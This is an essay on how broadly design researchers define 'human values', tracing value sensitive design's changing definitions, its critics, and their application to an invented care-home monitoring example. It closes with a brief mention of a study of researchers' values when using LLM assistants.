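# How broadly to define human values in technology design and ethics research

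## Why a design project needs a definition of values

In technology design, "human values" usually refers to the things designers try to protect besides making a system work, such as privacy, fairness, safety, and users' independence. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. Some use a loose definition that includes anything people consider important in life, while others use a strict one that includes only what people have good reason to consider important. Two teams working on the same product could draw quite different lists of values from the same interviews if one used the loose definition and the other the strict one.

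Much of the argument over how broadly to define human values has developed around value sensitive design (VSD), an approach that considers human values throughout the design of a technology, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1990s. Interest has spread well beyond that group. *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (Shilton, 2018), a review of thirty years of research on how people and computers work together, reports that 20 papers in a large computing library mentioned "human values" in 2000, 113 in 2010 and more than 210 by 2017. Only the early part of that rise far outpaced the growth of scholarly publishing in general. Shilton adds that researchers in the field still debate what counts as a value and whose values matter.

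### Whom to ask, what to write down, what wins

A design team soon has to take a position in that debate, because it must choose whom to ask about their values, which answers to record as values, and which of those values may override the others.

A design team can easily leave out people it should ask about their values. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning give the example of computerised medical records. Designers often built these systems with insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses in mind, and paid too little attention to patients, whose privacy was at stake. A team that defines values as whatever people hold dear has to find the patients and ask them. Defining values as what there is good reason to protect could let the team list patient privacy without meeting any patients, though it might then misjudge what they mind.

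Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, illustrate the choice of what to record with an example of students in Vienna who analysed a system for tracking the location of older customers inside a fashion shop. One group first read a list of value principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group, which had not read the list, went to the shop, talked to older customers, and came back with "helpfulness", meaning that a customer could get service on the spot. They learned that privacy became secondary for these customers once they got help in return for their location data. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a warning that ready-made lists prime people. That may be right, but only the second group is said to have visited the shop, and the visit alone might explain the result. Either way, the team still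 has to decide whether "helpfulness" is a value or just a mark of good service, which it cannot settle from the students' notes.

Recording everything and sorting it out later creates a lot of work for a team, because lists of values can get long. Across three case studies, each stakeholder (anyone a technology affects) named 16 to 19 values on average. For one telemedicine start-up, students identified 54 distinct ways the platform might violate values and 63 positive values it might promote.

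A design team also has to decide which values take priority. In the shop, the customers' own ranking would put helpfulness first. Under Spiekermann and Winkler's method, the organisation also checks that ranking against laws and international agreements, which might move privacy back to the top, or at least high enough to comply. Friedman and colleagues ask more generally whether moral values, such as a right to privacy, should outweigh or even "trump" non-moral ones, such as aesthetic preferences. A team that thinks they should needs to know which values on its list are moral, meaning that they concern how people ought to treat others, as justice, rights and welfare do.

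Companies as well as academics now face these choices. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), an international standard meant for organisations of every size, sets out processes for eliciting stakeholders' ethical values, ranking them and tracing them into a system's design. To follow the standard, an organisation needs some idea of what counts as a value.

### How value sensitive design works

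VSD combines three kinds of work. Conceptual investigations identify who is affected, which values are involved and what those values mean. Empirical investigations study those people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. Technical investigations examine how a technology's features support or hinder particular values, or build new features that support them better. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, list applications as varied as browser privacy, implantable medical devices and information systems for transitional justice.

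It is easiest to see how the parts work together in the browser project, which concerned informed consent and cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. As Friedman and colleagues describe it, the researchers began with the conceptual part, using the literature on research ethics to break informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked successive versions of two popular browsers against these criteria and found that, despite improvements since 1995, a newly installed browser in 1999 still accepted every cookie without informing the novice user. So they redesigned Mozilla, the open-source code for one of the two browsers (Netscape Navigator), to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived.

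Trials during this work revealed a problem that the five criteria did not cover. People who are constantly asked for consent may grow numb to the requests or start clicking by rote. The researchers therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Their account of informed consent was a working definition, one that a project adopts for its own purposes and may revise, as they did after these trials.

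VSD also gave the field the terms "direct stakeholders", for people who interact with a system or its output, and "indirect stakeholders", for everyone else affected by its use. In another project, researchers put a large screen in an office and showed live video of the plaza outside, to find out whether the view would benefit the office worker, who was the direct stakeholder. The people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders who appeared on the screen without knowing it, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30 in depth. More women than men were worried about their privacy, a difference the team could not have found by studying office workers alone.

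The category of indirect stakeholders has no clear boundary, and for some technologies it probably includes everyone. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. The same person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, like a city planner who uses a simulation of urban growth and lives in the city it simulates.

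### Economic worth, held values and normative values

Design researchers use "value" to mean what matters to people. They exclude the sense of economic worth, as in "this computer has a value of two thousand dollars." A family photograph, for example, might fetch nothing at auction and still matter enormously to its owner.

Most of the debate is about a distinction within this second sense, between held and normative values. A held value is something that a person or group treats as important. A normative value is something that people have good reason to treat as important, whether or not they do. The two often coincide, as when people care about their privacy and have good reason to. But people can also hold a value without good reason. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their gender, race or age,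 and "that does not make discrimination morally valuable". There can also be good reason to protect something that nobody in the project has thought of, or that matters to people who are not taking part, such as future generations.

Interviews and surveys can establish which values people hold but not, by themselves, which values people have good reason to hold. This makes normative values awkward for a design team, since somebody has to judge the reasons. Van de Poel, who writes about "design for values" (an umbrella term for approaches that build morally important values into technology), argues that a team should not accept stakeholders' stated values uncritically. He suggests that the team could scrutinize them through collective moral deliberation, open to values that no stakeholder has mentioned, instead of leaving the decision to the designers or their clients. This proposal depends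 heavily on whether deliberation can separate good reasons from the opinions of whoever argues best, which is open to question.

Moral values are only one kind of normative value, although the literature sometimes treats "normative" as another word for "moral". People have good reason to value music or a walk in the woods, for example, and neither has much to do with how they ought to treat anyone.

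A team can hold some values without requiring everyone to share them. The builders of UrbanSim, a simulation of city growth, committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy. They let residents and officials judge the simulated futures by whatever mattered to them, such as walkable neighbourhoods, property rights or minimal government intervention, and favoured none of these in advance. *About VSD*, the VSD group's own summary, similarly distinguishes the designers' values, the values the technology explicitly supports and the stakeholders' values.

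### Preferences, needs, norms and requirements

Values have several near neighbours, and interview notes tend to mix them all together.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason. Someone may prefer skiing to swimming simply because skiing is more fun. *Social Values and Norms* uses skiing as its example of an attitude that may rest on enjoyment rather than a value. A value usually involves some thought about what is worth wanting. *Sociology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) quotes the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn's 1951 definition of a value as a "conception, explicit or implicit" of the desirable.

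A need is something a person must have to live or function, and having one requires no conception of anything. A dehydrated man needs water even if he has not noticed that he is dehydrated.

A norm prescribes or forbids actions in a particular kind of situation, whereas a value applies across situations. Steinert explains that, for the sociologist Talcott Parsons, a value concerns a desirable end and a norm specifies how to reach it. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz also distinguishes the two by scope, saying in *Understanding values* that values "transcend specific actions and situations".

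A requirement is more concrete still, stating what the system must do specifically enough for an engineer to build it. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* gives an example that starts from the value of autonomy. A norm that serves autonomy is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and a requirement based on that norm is that the system always shows users the different options open to them. Moving from value to norm and from norm to requirement takes judgement, because neither step follows by logic alone.

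These borders are rough, so researchers who agree on all four descriptions can still disagree about how to classify a given remark.

### Breadth and precision

Critics often call the loose definition vague, which can mean that it is broad or that it is imprecise. A definition's breadth is how many kinds of things it counts as values. Its precision is how exactly it determines whether a given thing counts.

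The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* makes the same distinction for words of all kinds. A term is vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A term is general if it covers many things. "Prime number" is general but precise, because it covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases. People confuse the two because they also say "vague" when they mean "very general".

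Narrowing a definition of value does not necessarily make it more precise. If a team counted as a value every item that any stakeholder ticked on a questionnaire, its definition could be extremely broad, depending on the questionnaire, but almost perfectly precise, though it might be a bad definition for other reasons. If the team counted only matters of justice, its definition would be much narrower, but members could still disagree about whether a complaint over slow service was a matter of justice. Someone who objects that a definition is too loose should therefore say whether they mean that it is too broad or too imprecise, because the two faults need different repairs.

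A team may define values more precisely than ordinary speech does, as long as it says so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we should judge a line drawn through borderline cases by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much of ordinary usage it preserves, rather than by whether it is true. This seems a sensible standard for a project's working definition too.

### Six test cases

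Friedman and colleagues imagine a researcher asking an older person about a video monitoring system in the home. The person does not mind the family knowing that there are visitors, but does mind them knowing who the visitors are. When the researcher asks why, the person explains that there might be a new friend, and that this is not the family's business. From this follow-up question, the researcher learns that the complaint about the camera concerns privacy.

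The following illustration is invented. A care service plans to put motion sensors and a camera in the home of an older man who lives alone and receives care by day and by night. The design team interviews him and his daughter, looks over the plans, and ends up with six notes:

1. He wants to drink his morning tea undisturbed.
2. He wants only his doctor to know when he gets up.
3. He wants no carers of another ethnicity.
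4. His daughter wants an alarm to reach her within 30 seconds.
5. The camera will film the night carers, and nobody has mentioned this.
6. He would prefer the casing of the sensors to be green.

The following sections test each definition of value on these six cases. The tests show whether a case involves a value under that definition, and whether the definition is precise enough to give an answer.

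## Values as what people consider important in life

The definition of values in VSD was originally much narrower than it is now. Friedman and Hendry (2019) write in *Value Sensitive Design* that it covered matters of welfare and justice in 1997 and anything people consider important in life by 2006. In the 2019 wording, they keep that breadth but ask designers to focus on ethics.

### Welfare and justice

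Friedman gave the first definition in her introduction to *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, a 1997 collection of papers. She accepted that in some sense everything people do reflects their values, including her habit of drinking tea instead of soda and her choice of a Cezanne exhibit over a ball game. But the book was "principally concerned with values that deal with human welfare and justice", not with personal values like these.

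Although these are moral values, Friedman preferred the term "human values" because she wanted "to highlight the complexity of social life" and thought that "personal and conventional values can become morally implicated".

The division into moral, conventional and personal comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who sorted people's social judgements into these three domains. A judgement is moral if it prescribes how to act and people justify it by appealing to justice, fairness, rights or welfare. Conventional judgements concern shared ways of behaving that help social life run smoothly, such as how to greet a stranger. Personal judgements concern matters that people think each individual may decide alone.

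Friedman used the example of wearing a bathrobe to show how an act can move between domains. Most people in Western societies think that wearing one is the wearer's own business. But if somebody wore a bathrobe to a dignitary's funeral, many people would see a moral wrong as well as a breach of convention, because it would show disrespect. Mourners understand the convention about funeral dress as a way of honouring the dead, so somebody who ignores it may hurt them.

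A design team cannot tell from the topic of a remark which domain it belongs to. Suppose two residents of a care home both ask for a door that locks. One likes quiet, and the other is upset because staff keep walking in while she is undressed. Only the second request is clearly moral, and the team has to ask why each resident wants the lock to find that out. This method depends on people giving their real reasons, and they do not always do so. For example, someone who dislikes a neighbour can easily present the dislike as a matter of rights.

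### Anything important in life

The broad definition was in circulation by June 2003. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003), a draft of a chapter published in 2006, defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The published chapter uses the same definition and gives examples that are "both lofty and mundane", including children, friendship, art, morning tea, nice manners and clean air. Friedman had earlier used tea as the example of what the 1997 book would leave out.

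The chapter supports its definition by citing the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines this sense of value as a person's or society's principles or standards, or "the personal or societal judgement of what is valuable and important in life". The dictionary's definition is slightly different, because it treats a value as a principle, standard or judgement, whereas clean air and morning tea are things that people judge to be important. A team using the dictionary's definition might record that a man thinks a day should begin calmly, while a team using the chapter's could just write down "tea". The first note is more useful to a designer, who can choose among many ways to help a day begin calmly.

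All three of Turiel's domains now fell within VSD's scope. Friedman and colleagues say that VSD covers "all values, especially those with moral import", and they add virtue to the moral concerns of 1997. They also include conventions, such as standard technical protocols, and personal values, such as colour preferences in a graphical interface. In 1997, conventional and personal matters had been of interest mainly when they took on moral significance.

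The chapter also warns against confusing values with facts, since facts alone do not entail values. However, under the chapter's definition, morning tea is a value if the residents of a care home consider it important, and whether they do is a question of fact. The definition therefore covers held values, but the warning only makes sense for normative values, which the definition does not mention.

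Friedman has also relied on normative values. *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman's short entry for a collection of patterns for social change, calls value sensitive design (VSD) principled because it treats values such as justice and human dignity as having moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. A group's belief in slavery, for example, does not make slavery acceptable. This is plainly right about slavery, but it fits badly with a definition on which something becomes a value because people consider it important. Friedman could reply that "value" has a normative sense here. That would remove the contradiction, but VSD would then use one word both for what stakeholders report and for what designers should protect whatever stakeholders say.

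### A focus on ethics and morality

The current definition of a value is "what is important to people in their lives", and Friedman and Hendry add "with a focus on ethics and morality". Friedman and colleagues had already published the definition in their 2017 survey of methods.

The new wording is ambiguous because it drops "consider". Something can be important to a person because they think it is, or because their life would go worse without it. A man's kidneys, for example, are important to him even if he never thinks about them. Friedman and Hendry probably did not intend this second meaning, since elsewhere in the book they describe human values as "what people consider important in their lives". But a team working only from the definition could read it either way, and the two readings would give different answers about anything that nobody had thought to mention.

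The clause about ethics is harder to interpret. It makes ethics the focus for designers without restricting values to moral matters. Friedman and Hendry rule out that restriction when they say that the definition also "legitimates other considerations that are important to people in their lives".

The clause also does not make the definition more precise. To apply it, a team must know which things on its list are ethical, and the definition gives no test for that. Turiel's domains would provide one, but the definition does not refer to them. The definition also leaves open how much focus is enough. A team that spent most of its time on moral matters would satisfy the clause, but arguably so would a team that spent a third.

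The clause does impose a duty, since Friedman and Hendry say that researchers who work from the perspective of a particular culture, community or individual must bring out the ethical side of that perspective. A team that interviewed people and reported only their tastes in colour would not have followed the 2019 definition. The 2006 chapter asked for the same emphasis, but outside the definition, where it was easier to overlook.

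### The list of values

A definition this broad gives a team little idea of what to look for, so VSD researchers have listed specific values. In 2003 Friedman and Kahn discussed 12 values "with ethical import". Nine were human welfare, privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability, informed consent, freedom from bias, universal usability, and ownership and property. They chose these nine mostly because the values are central to two families of moral theory: deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights, and consequentialism, which judges them by their results. The other three, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability, were less familiar to researchers in human-computer interaction. The 2006 chapter added courtesy, making 13.

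Each value has a working definition. Privacy is a person's claim, entitlement or right to determine what information about them others may receive, and autonomy is people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them reach their goals. Other definitions need more work. Calmness is defined as a peaceful and composed state of mind, but its "ethical import" is not obvious, since somebody could be calm while being treated unjustly. The entry for freedom from bias describes systematic unfairness, which is the bias itself rather than freedom from it.

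The chapter acknowledges two limits of its list. Some of the values overlap, but they are listed separately because researchers discuss them in separate literatures. The list is also incomplete, and "perhaps no list could be" complete, at least in a chapter. The chapter mentions many other candidates, including compassion, humour, friendship and musicality.

Friedman and Hendry give reasons for and against having a list of values. A list may privilege the values on it and the groups who see themselves reflected in it, and critics have argued that it can hide values local to a community. Stakeholders could draw up their own list instead. But naming no values would miss a chance to get at least some of them taken seriously in design. This mattered in 2003, when design projects gave human values very little attention or money. Without a list, each new project would also have to identify and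 define its values from scratch.

Friedman and Hendry compare this with a dispute between Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen over capabilities, the things people are able to do and be. Nussbaum favours a definite list that every country should write into its constitution. Sen, as later writers interpret him, would let each group choose its own. Friedman and Hendry do not settle the question for VSD, but suggest that practice may be the best way to handle it.

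Friedman and Kahn wrote in 2003 that by including the 12 values they "suggest they have a distinct claim on resources in the design process". According to Friedman and Hendry, the "they" in "they have" meant human values in general, and the wording was unfortunately ambiguous. The June 2003 draft is harder to read that way. In it, Friedman and colleagues present "12 frequently implicated values that we suggest have a distinctive claim on resources", which seems to give the claim to those 12, though perhaps they just worded it loosely. The 2006 chapter leaves the claim out and offers the list only as an aid to suggesting values that a team should consider.

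### Why Friedman and Hendry keep the definition open

The defence of the broad definition begins with a long-standing disagreement in moral philosophy about what justice requires. Following the philosopher Michael Sandel, Friedman and Hendry describe a debate between those who would maximise welfare, those who would respect freedom and those who would promote virtue, and they add that some non-Western outlooks put harmony or community first. They do not expect these disagreements to end soon, and people will keep building technology in the meantime, so designers cannot wait for a resolution.

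Another premise is that projects differ. Around 2000, the VSD group decided not to specialise in any one value, technology or population. It hoped that working on many kinds of project would expose blind spots and produce methods that transfer between them. A definition tailored to privacy in web browsers might be useless to a team designing a missile system.

Friedman and Hendry conclude that VSD should not adopt a single ethical theory or specify in its definition what is important to people. Each project team supplies that content, so one might draw on Buddhist principles and another on consequentialism. Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics, which centres on relationships and responsibilities, to assess health care robots, and Cummings applied just war theory to the controls of a missile system. If philosophers resolve some of their disagreements, VSD researchers can revise the definition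 to match.

Friedman and Hendry argue that the focus on ethics, together with VSD's other commitments, keeps an open definition from counting anything at all as a value. A team that has to identify everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it, will have to think about who might be harmed. When these people's values conflict, the team will have to ask whose interests are more important, or how to reconcile them. In this way, they argue, VSD nudges designers towards well-being, dignity and justice without requiring a particular theory of any of them.

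### Critics on two sides

Friedman and Hendry describe two groups of critics of their definition of values. The first, mostly moral philosophers, wants VSD to take a normative position and finds the definition underspecified. The second thinks that the definition treats too much as universal, and that researchers should be able to start from the values of a particular culture, community or individual. Alan Borning, a co-author of the 2006 chapter, belongs to the second group. Friedman and Hendry call both complaints understandable, but say that their definition strikes "an appropriate balance".

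The philosophers complain that the definition does not specify which of the things people care about deserve protection, while the other critics suspect that VSD has a particular moral outlook built in. Both groups could be right, because a definition could easily rest on the assumption that everyone shares a common morality without specifying what that morality is. Criticism from opposite directions therefore does not show that the definition is balanced.

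The suspicion about universal values has some basis, though more in VSD's other claims than in the words "important to people". In 2006 Friedman and colleagues made the empirical claim that people everywhere share certain values but express them differently. Inuit families in igloos, for example, have conventions that ensure some privacy without separate rooms. In 2019 Friedman and Hendry gave no definitive answer on whether universal values exist, but they still called well-being, dignity and justice "values of a universal nature".

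### Does the defence work?

Moral philosophers do disagree, and design projects do vary, but these are much better reasons for a broad definition than for an imprecise one.

One argument for a broad definition of values is that it suits a variety of projects. Friedman and Hendry describe a study by Mok and Hyysalo of whether to put solar panels on the Dipoli, a heritage building at Aalto University in Finland. The relevant values included cultural heritage, the prestige of the campus and ecological modernisation. A definition limited to welfare and justice would not easily have covered the first two. The broad definition let the researchers take all of them seriously, and they arrived at the idea of "subtle visibility", meaning panels that would generate a good deal of energy without spoiling the roofline. Even so, a broad definition should include a criterion for what is important enough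 to count.

Disagreement among moral theories does not require that either. Theories can differ on whether welfare may override rights and still treat both as moral matters. Turiel's account of the moral domain is neutral in roughly this way, and so is the 2006 chapter's list of moral concerns. The VSD definition could have included either one without favoring Kant or the utilitarians. Adherents of some outlooks might still object to where the boundary is drawn, so the definition would not be perfectly neutral, but neither is the current wording.

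A general definition of values should leave some questions to each project. A team can hardly say what privacy requires in a man's bedroom, for example, before it knows something about the man and the bedroom. Other questions are the same in every project, such as how important something must be to count as a value, how to recognise a moral value, and what to do about a stakeholder who wants something unjust. Leaving these out of the definition only postpones the problem, because every team then has to answer them, probably in a hurry and perhaps without noticing.

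The examples in the defence do not show that teams can decide which considerations matter morally without an ethical theory, because van Wynsberghe and Cummings each used one to do so. The examples show that the definition is compatible with different theories, but they provide little evidence about teams that have none, which is why some critics think VSD needs an ethical theory of its own.

The claim that VSD nudges designers towards justice is similar. Friedman and Hendry support it with what they call an idealized account of a project, in which each step leads the designers to the next moral question. Many teams would plausibly follow that path, though designers can ignore a nudge. But most of the nudging comes from the duty to look for everyone affected and consider harms to them, which a team could accept under almost any definition of values.

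Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021), in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, defend the openness of VSD as a whole. They argue that an approach that is too open gives designers too little practical guidance, while one that is too specific may prescribe steps that do not suit the situation. They compare VSD to a compass, which helps people find their way through unfamiliar country. The comparison fits VSD's methods well but its definition of values less well, because a compass gives a precise direction and leaves only the route open, while "ethics and morality" may point two teams in different directions.

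Teams can reduce the damage by writing down their definitions. In one study of trust online, Friedman and two colleagues defined trust as a relationship between people in which one person is vulnerable to another but believes that the other will not harm them. The Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, in a publication on the same subject, used the word for systems that perform as expected. Because both groups said what they meant, readers can see that the findings are about different things despite the shared word. If teams do this, leaving definitions to each project is tolerable, although it makes results harder to combine.

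### Sorting the six cases

The table applies each definition to the older man's home.

| Case | Welfare and justice (1997) | Considered important in life (2006) | Important, with a focus on ethics (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undisturbed morning tea | Not usually a value | A value | A value, probably outside the focus |
| 2. Only his doctor knows when he gets up | A value | A value | A value, within the focus |
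| 3. No carers of another ethnicity | Probably not a value | A value | A value, though one that raises a moral problem |
| 4. An alarm within 30 seconds | His safety is a value | His safety is a value; the 30 seconds is unclear | His safety is a value; the 30 seconds is unclear |
| 5. Filming the night carers | Their privacy is a value | Depends on what the carers think | Unclear |
| 6. A green casing | Not a value | Unclear | Unclear |

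The doctor case is the easiest because the man wants to control who receives information about him, which is almost exactly how the VSD list defines privacy.

The 2006 chapter lists morning tea as an example of a value. In Friedman's 1997 account, it would have been a personal matter, like the preference for tea over soda, but it could become a moral one, as the bathrobe did. If carers kept walking in during a man's morning tea because a sensor showed he was up, he might reasonably feel that they were not respecting him.

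The daughter considers a fast alarm important, so read literally, the definition might count the 30 seconds as a value. The words "in life" weigh against this reading, since what matters in her life is presumably her father's safety. Friedman and colleagues also advise teams to list the benefits and harms to each stakeholder and then match them to values. A late alarm could harm the father's health, so a team would match that harm to human welfare and treat the 30 seconds as a requirement. The advice is sensible, but teams need it because the definition does not separate values from requirements.

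The green casing raises the question of how important something must be to count as a value. The 2006 chapter includes colour preferences among personal values, so the man's preference for green would qualify as a value. But the chapter's own definition seems to exclude it, since hardly anyone considers the colour of a sensor important in life, and the man said only that he would prefer green. The 2019 wording does not resolve this conflict.

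The man's refusal of carers from another ethnic group is clearly a value under the 2006 definition if he considers it important. Van de Poel accepts the 2019 wording as a broad characterisation but raises discrimination as a problem for it. The focus on ethics should make the team notice the injustice, and they can weigh "freedom from bias", which is on the list, against his demand. But his demand stays on the list of values too. Even the 1997 definition might not clearly exclude it, because Turiel's domains sort judgements by the reasons people give, and the man could say that he has a right to choose who washes him.

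The night carers have said nothing about the camera, possibly because nobody has told them about it. Under the 1997 definition, their privacy is at stake whether or not they complain. Under the 2006 definition, it counts only if somebody considers it important, and the team's notes don't show whether anybody does. The 2019 wording would cover it if "important to people" includes things that affect their lives without their knowledge. VSD's rule about indirect stakeholders is more useful here than any of the definitions because it requires the team to ask the carers.

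## Values as found in people's own practices

A value sensitive design (VSD) team has to find out what people value, whichever VSD definition of values it adopts. Some researchers think the team should watch what people do and listen to how they talk about it, without deciding beforehand which values it will find.

### Arriving with a list

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche made this case in 2009 in *Values as Lived Experience*. They thought VSD was a helpful framework, but objected to its list of values, its limited guidance on empirical methods, and the order of its design process.

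They worry that researchers who take a list of values into the field will project it onto whatever they see. Suppose a woman turns the camera in her kitchen to face the wall. A team with "privacy" on its list will probably record privacy as her concern. But she may be ashamed that her children think she needs watching, and even excellent privacy settings would not change that. VSD's proponents admit that their list is incomplete, but this doesn't help a team notice what is missing.

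Even without a list of values, a team can create the same problem by choosing a value before doing fieldwork. A team that defines trust and then interviews people about it will learn a lot about trust, but perhaps nothing about what bothers those people more. Le Dantec and colleagues wanted fieldwork to influence which values a team studies. They presented three field studies to illustrate methods for drawing out the values that people express locally.

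Studies like these can show that open-ended fieldwork reveals values nobody expected. Showing that a list would have hidden those values would require a second team to study the same people using a list. The Vienna fashion-shop exercise came close to this comparison, but apparently only one group visited the shop.

VSD is also less rigid in practice than the objection suggests. The browser researchers revised their account of informed consent after their trials, though they had chosen informed consent as the value before the trials began. Friedman and colleagues partly addressed the complaint about methods in their 2017 survey, which describes 14 methods.

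### Universal values, and whose list it is

Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*, also want more room for the values of particular people and places. Borning had co-written the 2006 chapter, so this was partly self-criticism. They argue that VSD overclaims in several respects and that this has discouraged other researchers from adopting it.

One claim they want to temper is that certain values are universal, although cultures express them differently. Writing on VSD illustrates this claim with privacy in igloos. The claim is hard to assess because it depends heavily on how the value is defined. If privacy means any custom that lets people sometimes leave each other alone, every society probably has it, but a designer learns almost nothing from that. If it means a right to decide who receives information about oneself, as on the VSD list, the claim is far more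 interesting but needs far more evidence, such as the kind psychologists try to gather with large surveys. Either way, the design team still has to find out what the people it is designing for expect.

Borning and Muller do not recommend pure relativism as the alternative, which holds that a value is right for whoever holds it and that outsiders have no basis for criticising it. A team that believed this could not object to racial discrimination where it was customary. It would also get little help with ordinary disputes, because people who share a culture often disagree. An older man and his night carers may have grown up on the same street and want opposite things from a camera. Relativism doesn't even protect local communities from overbearing designers, since imposing values on others might be part of the designers' own culture.

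Lists of values can still be useful. Borning and Muller would keep them as prompts for a team to consider, but put them in context. For the value sensitive design (VSD) list, that would include explaining that most of its values are rooted in deontology and consequentialism. A team working with people who think mainly in terms of family duty or harmony could then guess which of those people's values the list is likely to cover poorly.

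Borning and Muller also ask for publications to give participants a stronger voice and to make the researchers' own voice clearer. This matters for discovering values because when a paper reports that "participants valued autonomy", readers cannot tell whether a participant said so or a researcher interpreted a remark such as "I don't want my son choosing my dinner". If the paper quotes the remark, readers can judge the interpretation for themselves.

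### Values as hypotheses

In *Values as hypotheses*, JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) follow the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey in treating a value as a hypothesis that remains unconfirmed until somebody acts on it. They try to avoid choosing between universal and merely local values, and deny both that moral values are unchangeable truths and that values are just "local expressions of individual and group preferences".

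JafariNaimi and colleagues start from the problem that the same value can be worth pursuing in one design and not in another. Independence is a good reason to give an older man sensors that let him go on living alone, but a bad reason to have carers wait for him to ask before they help him up from the floor. The University of Washington's *Values as Hypotheses*, a summary of the project, describes the usual response as a two-step logic in which researchers first understand values better and then apply them to design. JafariNaimi and colleagues think this logic overlooks how values help people decide how to act. They would have the team begin with a troubling situation and ask what about it calls for action and what that action should be.

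Suppose a man has started staying in bed until his morning carer leaves. The team guesses that his dignity is at stake because he dislikes a near-stranger seeing him in his pyjamas. It asks the carer to knock and wait in the kitchen. If he gets up, the guess gains some support, and the team learns that for this man dignity has to do with being dressed. If he stays in bed, he may be tired, or the bedroom may be cold. The team needed some idea of dignity to make this guess, but not a finished definition.

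One weakness of the comparison with science is that someone must decide what would confirm a value. Suppose the care service gives in to the man who wants no carers of another ethnicity, and the household becomes peaceful. From his point of view, the action worked. It looks like a failure only if the team also considers the carers who lost their shifts, and doing so already assumes that fair treatment matters. A pragmatist could reply that fairness is also a hypothesis, one that people have tested for a very long time. That seems right, but it means that in any single project the team relies on many values it isn't testing, which is similar to starting with a list of values.

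In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) draw on Dewey to describe values as "evaluative devices" that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with the rest of their society. People use these values to judge new situations, and those situations can change the values.

Van de Poel and Kudina explain such changes through three forms of value taken from Dewey: immediate value, value as the result of inquiry, and generalised value. For example, a woman feels uneasy when she notices a camera lens in her living room, which is an immediate valuing. She thinks about it, talks to her daughter, and concludes that she minds being watched by strangers but not by her family. This conclusion is the result of inquiry. If she later applies it to her doorbell and her television, and her neighbours come to think the same way, it has become a generalised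 value.

In this account, technology changes values by creating what Dewey called indeterminate situations, in which people can't work out how to respond from their existing values. They may then adapt an old value or form a new one.

Methods that start by asking people what they value record those values before the technology arrives, and the technology may change them. A team that interviews residents in March and installs cameras in June should probably interview them again in September. A change in their answers would not show why they changed their minds, because residents who no longer mind the cameras may have found that their fears were groundless or may have given up objecting.

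### What designers do when asked about their values

*Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024) challenges interviewers' usual assumption that people have values inside them and can report them on request. The study uses discursive psychology, which examines what speakers accomplish by talking, such as defending a choice or making a good impression, rather than treating their words as reports of an inner state.

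*Documentation for ‘design decision-making 2020 interviews’ (DDM2020) data* (Cooper, 2021) describes the interviews. Liz Cooper, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, spoke by video to sixteen product designers between July and October 2020, for about 45 minutes each. Their products included a yoga mat, a compost bin and a plastic cup. Cooper asked how they had made decisions in a project of their choice, what part their personal values had played, and who was responsible for sustainability. Cooper transcribed extracts for close analysis, marking pauses, laughter and changes of pace.

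When Cooper asked designers how values influenced their work, many explained where their values had come from but had trouble describing how those values affected their decisions. According to Heriot-Watt University's summary of the research, they often mentioned childhood experiences in nature, or having eaten more vegetarian food from a young age. These stories made their commitment to sustainability seem reasonable and long-standing rather than a personal bias. One vehicle designer, after many years in the car industry, admitted he disliked cars and recalled riding a bike as a boy in Yorkshire.

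The study concludes that people asked to identify their values may be managing how they appear to the interviewer, and not revealing an underlying mental state. The evidence better supports the first claim alone, because people can manage their image and tell the truth at the same time. A man who tells a flattering story about his bicycle may really dislike cars. Discursive psychology deliberately analyses talk and not mental states, so the study was unlikely to find evidence of one. The vehicle designer's interviewer had also asked how he came to focus on sustainability and whether that focus came from him, and these questions encourage a life story.

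Cooper recruited mostly through LinkedIn, from people whose profiles said they worked on or were interested in sustainable design. They had a public identity to maintain, so they may have managed it more than other people would. Their difficulty in explaining how values influenced decisions also does not show that values had no influence. Cooper's thesis, *Navigating expectations for sustainable product design*, reports that some designers portrayed themselves as having little power over such decisions, and a designer whose boss chose the material will struggle to explain how their own values shaped the choice.

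Even the weaker conclusion matters for VSD interviews and for Turiel's domains, since both rely on the reasons people give. If people choose their reasons partly to sound reasonable, interviews will make their values look more principled than they are. A team can guard against this by spending time with people and comparing what they say with what they do.

### Twelve researchers and their chatbots

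In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied people who use large language models as research assistants, starting from particular incidents to get closer to practice. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and much of it relies on values that developers specify in advance or infer from large sets of preference data. The study asked which values users themselves see at stake and how they would like to act on them.

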